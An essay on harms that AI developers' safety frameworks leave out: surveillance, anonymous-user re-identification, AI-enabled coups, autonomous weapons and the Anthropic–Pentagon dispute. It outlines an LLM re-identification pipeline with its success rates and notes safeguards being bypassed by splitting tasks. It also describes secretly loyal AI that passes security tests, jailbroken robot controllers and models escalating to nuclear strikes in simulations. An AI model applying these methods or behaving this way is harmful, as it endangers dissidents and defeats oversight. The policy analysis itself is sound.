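Critics can fairly object that developers have built their most formal safeguards around disasters that have not happened, while AI-assisted fraud and abuse already have many victims. According to *Position*, most AI safety frameworks deal inadequately with AI-generated child abuse material, even though earlier research found that the marginal risk was immediate and measurable. Experimental evidence also supports the objection, since AI-tailored emails got more than twice as many clicks as generic ones, while the best public trial of novices in a biology laboratory found no significant uplift.

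Developers can reply that frontier safety frameworks were never meant to cover all misuse. A capability threshold is useful because it can delay a model's release before anyone uses it to cause irreversible harm. Delaying one chatbot would do little to reduce fraud, since criminals already have adequate tools, and it would deprive many honest customers of a better chatbot. Police, banks and platforms also have long experience with fraud.

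This is a good defence of leaving fraud without a threshold, but it does not justify publishing so little about it. Under their frameworks, developers report how each new model performs on dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They could also run a standard phishing experiment on each new model and report the results, and publish yearly counts of the accounts they close for fraud. A regulator that collected those counts from every developer could estimate the combined harm, which no company can see from its own records.

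## Surveillance and political repression: left to usage policies and law

Brundage and colleagues put surveillance, profiling and repression in the same domain as disinformation, but the two concerns have since been treated differently. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and European guidance also covers it. None of the seven developers compared earlier has a capability threshold for surveillance, and OpenAI's legal framework does not name it among its systemic risks. That leaves surveillance to usage policies and law, but its victims may be hiding from the police and so unable to report it as fraud victims can.

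### Surveillance in the drafts of the EU Code

The first draft of the European Union's Code of Practice, from November 2024, mentioned large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance as further risks that developers might identify. CDT Europe (2024), a civil society organisation in Brussels, asked the drafters to move both to the main list of risks. It argued that developers would prioritise the risks named in the Code, and that the draft gave more weight to speculative dangers than to documented ones.

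The request was weaker on surveillance than on privacy. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer either to a model leaking personal data from its training or to freedom from government surveillance. Nearly all of CDT Europe's evidence was about the first. CDT Europe wrote one sentence on mass surveillance, about models' ability to process personal data indiscriminately on a large scale, and did not describe a government using a model against its critics.

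The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) cut the main list of risks to cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A second list, of risks that developers could consider, included privacy but did not mention surveillance. Oliver and colleagues wrote that some of the dropped risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR). CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights.

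The final Code of July 2025 kept the same four risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers are also expected to identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The final text gives privacy and the concentration of power as examples of areas where these could arise. A developer could therefore treat surveillance as a systemic risk under the Code, but is not required to.

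### What a general-purpose model adds

Face recognition and network analysis, the main tools of automated surveillance before 2022, could show that two people had met or exchanged messages, but could not interpret what they said. Keyword filters searched text, but people could evade them with slang, irony or a misspelt name.

A language model can translate intercepted messages, interpret coded expressions, summarise thousands of conversations and answer an official's questions about them in ordinary language. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so a government would need more than 8,000 analysts to read everything. If a small language model costs ten cents per million tokens, it could read the same messages for about $130 a day. These figures are assumptions. The model would misunderstand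 some messages, but officials would only have to check the ones it flagged.

The same model can rank people by how closely officials should watch them. Ranking produces many false alarms when the people a government is looking for are rare. If 100 of the million are organising protests, and the model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it will list about 10,100 people, of whom 90 are organisers. No fair court would accept that list as evidence, but a security service might consider 10,100 a reasonable number of people to question, and the questioning could also frighten the roughly 10,000 who were wrongly flagged.

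### Re-identifying anonymous users

Researchers have measured one part of this work, identifying the person behind an anonymous account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts, with names, user names and web links removed. The agent correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and did work that could take a human investigator hours.

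To find out what the language models contributed, Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches accounts against a fixed set of candidates:

1. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as profession, interests and writing style.
2. Software converts the clues into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A reasoning model compares the closest candidates with the account and chooses the likeliest.
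4. A model rates its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards any below a chosen level.

The table gives recall, the share of people the method identified, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, agent with web search | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, agent with web search | 25–52% | 72–90% |
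| Hacker News accounts matched to LinkedIn profiles | 45.1% | 99% |
| One person's comments matched across Reddit film communities | 2.8% | 99% |

On the third test, an older method that did not use language models reached 0.1% recall at the same precision, while the new system without its reasoning step reached 4.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reasoning step, in which a model evaluates the evidence after the search has produced a shortlist.

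These results probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. People who publish their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and deleting their names afterwards does not make their posts more guarded. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks. That may be optimistic for some uses, because most of their matching tests assumed every account had a match among the candidates. If a government compared a forum's users with its own citizens, many accounts would belong to foreigners, and any citizen it matched to those accounts would be the wrong person.

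One test did involve people whose names had been withheld. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists, with parts redacted to protect their privacy. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and it gave names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these to be correct, but they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain. An earlier researcher had got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. The new agent didn't need to do this, although it refused or gave no answer in the other 22 cases.

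If the Hacker News results held for 100,000 accounts, a government would spend at most $400,000, correctly identify about 67,000 people and wrongly accuse about 7,400 others. Even with much lower recall, it would get thousands of names.

### Governments among the customers

OpenAI has reported that several customers appeared to be working on surveillance for a state. In February 2025, it described accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on another company's model.

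In October 2025, OpenAI reported closing more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a tool that would scan social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing travel bookings with police records. These cases are good evidence of what officials and their contractors want, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used the systems.

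A government can also avoid commercial chatbots by training its own language model. In March 2025, the Guardian reported that Israel's military intelligence had trained one on intercepted Palestinian communications so that officers could ask it about the people they were monitoring. Commercial developers' usage policies and tests would not have covered that model.

### Usage policies and the EU's bans

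OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers from building face recognition databases without people's consent, scoring individuals by their social behaviour, or predicting crimes solely from personal traits. It allows national security and intelligence work only with OpenAI's review and approval. Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but not for domestic surveillance, a restriction that later contributed to its dispute with the Pentagon.

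Distinguishing between foreign and domestic targets makes sense under national law, which usually protects citizens more strongly, but less sense under the 2018 definition of malicious use, under which harm is judged from the victim's point of view. An exiled journalist is a foreign target for the country where she now lives and a domestic critic of the one she left.

Companies sometimes enforce their rules against governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But this enforcement relied on a newspaper investigation, and a company may be unable to monitor what a customer does inside a classified network.

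The EU AI Act goes further than these policies because it also applies to models that an authority builds for itself. TechRepublic's *New EU AI Act Compliance Guide Released* gives facial recognition and social scoring as examples of banned uses. The actual bans, which have applied since February 2025, are narrower. They include:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life;
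- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
- inferring someone's political opinions, religion or race from biometric data;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

The Act also forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims, locating suspects in serious crimes and preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks. Even in these cases, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

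These bans were designed mainly for surveillance technology that predates chatbots. None specifically forbids a government from using a language model to summarise intercepted messages or identify an anonymous critic from their writing, though data protection and interception laws may. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the work where a language model would help intelligence services most.

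### Why no developer has a threshold

One explanation, largely true but incomplete, is that the harm depends more on data and state power than on the model. A government needs access to messages, records or cameras, and it needs police and prisons to punish the people it finds. But a biological weapon also needs materials and equipment that no chatbot supplies, and every developer in the comparison has a threshold for those weapons. Surveillance also doesn't always need secret data, since Lermen and colleagues used posts that anyone could read.

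Their study also shows that developers could measure at least one relevant ability by repeating its tests on each new model and reporting recall, precision and cost. Surveillance meets OpenAI's measurability criterion better than nuclear weapons do, although a re-identification score would not measure how many people a government later arrested.

However, current tests are poorly suited to detecting this gain. Developers usually measure how much a model helps a novice, but governments already employ skilled investigators. If an investigator and a model each identify 67% of the people they look for, the uplift ratio used for biology shows no gain because it compares only success rates. But if the investigator needs three hours per person at $40 an hour and the model costs $4 per person, the government can investigate 30 times as many people for the same money. OpenAI's "net new" criterion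 would count this gain because it includes cost.

Governments also have divided interests. They regulate developers, buy their models and, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, help to test them. A government agency obviously wants to know whether a model could break into its networks, but it has little reason to measure how useful the model would be to a secret police force. No developer or agency has given this as its reason for leaving surveillance out of model assessments. The explanation does fit the AI Act, in which European governments accepted limits on their police but kept an exclusion for national security.

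A simpler explanation is that a gradual loss of free speech meets neither the developers' criterion for severity nor their criterion for speed. The Code likewise focuses on harms that are specific to the most advanced models and can outpace defences. Surveillance does not require those models, since a government can read its citizens' messages with a small, cheap model that is a year or two old.

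Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that the law is the right way to govern lawful authorities. Police and intelligence services sometimes need to intercept messages, and courts and parliaments have more right than an AI company to decide when they may. A capability threshold would also work poorly, because summarising a dissident's messages takes the same ability as summarising any other text, and a developer could not withhold that ability without making the model useless.

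This argument is persuasive for countries whose courts can overrule the government. Where the ruling party writes the laws and appoints the judges, repression may be legal, and the law does not protect its victims. A threshold would not help them much either, because their government could download an open-weight model or train its own. Developers would do more good by publishing how well new models can re-identify people, so that those at risk know how little anonymity they have, and by disclosing which government agencies have exceptions to their usage policies.

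### AI-enabled coups

Concern about AI and state power has partly returned in a different form. The 2018 report set aside the concentration of power as a systemic risk, and Slattery and colleagues classify it as a socioeconomic harm, separate from misuse. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought treated it as something particular people might do deliberately. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

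The argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government, or stay in office illegally, needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and such plans often fail because enough of them refuse. AI that could replace these people would remove that obstacle. This extends the older argument about surveillance, in which software replaces the analysts who read messages.

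Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. First, a head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Second, the leaders of an AI company could build a system that is secretly loyal to them, which would pass its security tests and then serve those leaders once an army or ministry had adopted it. Third, a few insiders could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking. If armies came to depend on autonomous weapons, for example, someone with such access might disable some and take over others during a constitutional crisis.

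All three depend on AI systems that are more capable than those of 2025 and more deeply embedded in armies and governments. Nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence, and a plotter would face rival institutions with their own AI. But the argument holds even if the whole plan is unlikely, because a successful coup could be very hard to reverse. A coup therefore fits the developers' criteria for inclusion better than ordinary surveillance does.

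The proposed remedies also differ from a capability threshold for outside customers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, hold their own leaders to rules against misuse, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also argue that governments should buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals, but it could increase the danger from the company's own executives or from officials with privileged access.

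No leading developer has adopted a threshold for coups, but two address parts of the concern. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers misuse by its own employees. In January 2026, Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control. Claude should also refuse such help if Anthropic itself asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, rules out their use for persecution and mass surveillance.

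Under such rules, a model acts like a soldier who refuses an illegal order. The rules could stop a customer, or an employee who can only send the model instructions, but they would not stop someone with enough control over the model to retrain it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about that person in their writing on secret loyalties.

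## Autonomous weapons and drone attacks: left to arms control, defence policy and contracts

The physical-security domain of the 2018 report covered two threats that have since developed separately. States have built weapons that can select their own targets, and terrorists and criminals have carried out attacks with commercial drones. Diplomats and defence ministries deal with the state weapons, while police, soldiers and aviation regulators deal with the drone attacks. No leading AI developer has a capability threshold for either threat.

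### Drones and vehicles in the hands of armed groups

Drone attacks by armed groups have spread quickly, though mostly without the autonomy expected in the 2018 report. A person usually still flies a cheap commercial drone by remote control. In August 2018, six months after the report was published, two drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as he gave a speech in Caracas. Mexican cartels have since dropped bombs from drones hundreds of times, according to army figures. In August 2025, an armed group in Colombia used a drone to bring down a police helicopter, killing at least 12 officers.

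In one of the most ambitious attacks of this kind, in June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to strike several air bases at once. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator. According to the 2018 report, attackers would need software for an attack of this size, but Ukraine found enough pilots, which a small terrorist group could not easily do. The operation is good evidence that cheap drones can do great damage in numbers, but not that one person could launch such an attack alone.

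Driverless vehicles, which the UCL workshop put in its top group, have mattered less so far. In two attacks on 1 January 2025, the attackers drove the vehicles themselves. One killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a truck into a crowd, and the other, a soldier, blew up a rented Tesla outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, which is the developers' usual argument about marginal risk. The developers' frameworks would not have covered the case because ordinary explosives fall outside their weapons domains.

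The 2018 report described drone manufacturers as the most promising place to intervene, and governments have partly followed that advice. American rules now require most drones to broadcast their identity and position. But in January 2025 DJI, the largest manufacturer, stopped blocking flights over sensitive sites in the United States and began warning pilots instead. An attacker who builds a drone from parts can avoid both identity broadcasting and flight blocking.

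### What states have fielded

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that such weapons are already in use and spreading fast. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing by Stop Killer Robots, names Ukraine as one place where armies have deployed them. An Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, was more cautious, citing activists who said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in certain cases but not widely.

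Part of this difference comes from what people count as selecting a target. On many Ukrainian drones, a pilot picks the target and software flies the last few hundred metres, because Russian jamming can cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These drones do not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human has chosen the target. But they already carry a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles, so an army could let the software select targets without redesigning the aircraft.

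Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a weapon selected its own target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected anyone to attack. Inspecting the wreckage, or even the software, may not reveal whether a person approved the strike.

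### The UN talks

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Talks on autonomous weapons began with a mandate agreed in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A group of governmental experts took over after 2016. The mandate recorded by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025) allowed the group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature.

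Support for a treaty grew during 2026. At the experts' session in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. The CCW's review conference in November was the best opportunity to start them.

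Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the final days. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is unusually detailed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
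3. That night, supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
4. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, Russia's objections had removed both phrases, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

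About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The new mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one because states must now draft an instrument within two years instead of listing what one might contain. The experts may also recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the path to a binding instrument remained open.

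The states that resisted the word "negotiate" can also block the instrument. Supporters could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. An autonomous weapons treaty without those two countries could still make such weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build them.

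Under the ICRC's proposal, a binding text would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. This goes further than requiring a human somewhere in the process, because some weapons would be illegal however carefully a commander used them.

### Defence policy and the limits of AI law

Until states reach an agreement, national policy matters more. The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say that a human must approve each strike, though people often read it that way. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

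The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through testing and high-level approval. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand and stop it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

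Under this process, as under a frontier safety framework, an organisation tests a system before release and a senior group decides whether to release it. But the department both buys the system and judges it, and it publishes little about the results. It can also rewrite the directive, as a developer can rewrite its framework.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, whoever makes them. Its preamble justifies this on the grounds that defence policy has its own place in the EU treaties and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have not extended that law in 13 years. The general rules of war still apply, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no treaty specifies how much of that judgement a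 machine may make.

The international AI safety summits narrowed their subject less explicitly. The declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In their 2024 Seoul statement, ministers described models that could help "non-state actors" develop or use chemical and biological weapons. Neither text set rules for armed forces, whose use of AI was already the subject of a separate series of summits called REAIM. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews only general-purpose AI, so it does not cover a narrow program that steers a drone.

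The Seoul wording specifies non-state actors as the attackers. A threat model built around them excludes a defence ministry, however many people its weapons might kill. But the 2018 report had counted governments among the possible attackers.

### How developers relaxed their military rules

Without a treaty, developers' own policies on military customers became important. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its principles in February 2025. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the Google executive James Manyika wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports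 national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law but do not rule out any particular use.

OpenAI had relaxed its rules earlier, in January 2024, when it removed an outright ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. The Intercept noticed the change, which left in place a ban on using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, and gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA. By the end of 2024 it was also working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

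In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its published terms let the department use them for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends heavily on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human to approve each strike and which the Pentagon can change. The Pentagon therefore largely decides how strict the limit is.

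### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which already had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused similar terms. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, Anthropic permitted weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It forbade only fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not dictate how the military operates.

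Anthropic said it restricted use in fully autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, and use in mass surveillance of Americans because it would violate their fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting any part in battlefield decisions. In a statement quoted in Her Campus' *Automized Killings*, he called these "the role of the military" and said the two restrictions concerned broad areas of use.

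On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one of them that month, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August Lin struck the designation down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

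A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was also deliberate manipulation, and that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two rulings can coexist because the Californian case concerned a law that requires a bad motive, while the majority in Washington found that the other law does not.

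Some of the evidence for the danger was modest. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

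The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work, though not from the rest of the federal government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, but the evidence is thin: three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

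If the decision stands, its reasoning could affect other developers, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could describe almost any safety restriction as manipulation when it interferes with military work. A developer that wanted a threshold for autonomous weapons would have to consider that its largest government customer might treat the safeguard as a security risk.

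### The argument that CBRN hides military use

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons and so neglected the AI systems that armies already used for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. It gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model of the time passed that threshold, so the military could use existing models without triggering the rule.

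Their main evidence comes from Gaza, where Israel's army used systems called Gospel and Lavender to help select targets. In April 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. If the first two figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that analysts consult.

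Khlaaf and colleagues concede that neither system is a foundation model, but they treat both as precedents for what commercial models would soon do. They cite companies already offering to generate targeting reports for the Pentagon. Their prediction has held up well. By 2026, a leading commercial model was supporting a bombing campaign, and its developer was in court over the limits of such work.

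Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from models' training data, because it could help an army identify and track people. This remedy is less convincing, because a model that had never seen anyone's personal data could still look it up or work through files an army gave it. The agent that unmasked anonymous forum users in experiments by Lermen and colleagues, for example, searched the live web. The other proposal from Khlaaf and colleagues, to keep military systems separate from commercial models, would address this better. It would also protect armies from attacks on commercial models, a vulnerability they consider serious.

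Developers have two good replies. The first is that a weapon is a system in which the model is only one part. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the CCW experts provisionally agreed, likewise describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The same model might be safe in a system that only sorts photographs but lethal in one that fires weapons. The second is that a developer testing the model alone cannot know the sensors, the rules of engagement or the officer who reads the output, while a defence ministry can test the model together with them.

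The other reply is that elected governments have the authority to decide when to use force. Amodei accepts that operational decisions belong to the military. A company that set a threshold for targeting would be judging its own government's conduct in war, and perhaps choosing which governments deserve its help.

The reply about authority is right about who should decide, but the UN talks have produced no rules, the EU has excluded the subject, and the American directive leaves the judgement to the department that wants the weapon. A further difficulty with the technical reply is that capability thresholds apply when a model becomes good enough to be dangerous, whereas Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because its model was not good enough. A model that mistakes a school bus for an army lorry could kill the wrong people without reaching any threshold. A more accurate model may spare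 them but also make an illegal war easier to fight. One score cannot express both dangers, so a test of military use would have to report the model's errors as well as its skill.

### Tests of escalation and robot control

Researchers have published several tests of this kind, mostly outside the developers' frameworks. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, ranging from peaceful talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict, and their escalation was hard to predict.

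That study had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues later gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models agreed with the experts on many decisions but differed significantly on others, so an officer could come to trust a model because of its ordinary advice and then be surprised by it at a critical moment.

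Newer models have not clearly become more restrained. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. Every scenario involved nuclear powers close to war, and no real lives were at stake, so the figure does not estimate what a model would recommend to a real government. The result is still a reason to test a model before a government takes advice from it.

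There is less evidence on physical control. Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that ChatGPT could write code to fly a real drone, using simple commands that engineers had prepared. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tricked language models that controlled a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car into accepting harmful orders, such as hitting pedestrians or finding a good place for a bomb. The 2018 report had predicted attacks on the AI inside other people's machines, and language models make such attacks easier because the attacker can use plain sentences.

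Anthropic came closest to measuring uplift. In its 2025 Project Fetch experiment, it split eight employees without robotics experience into two teams, only one of which had Claude, and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Eight people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer could repeat the experiment with more people and an unarmed drone, since finding and following an object takes much the same skill whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb.
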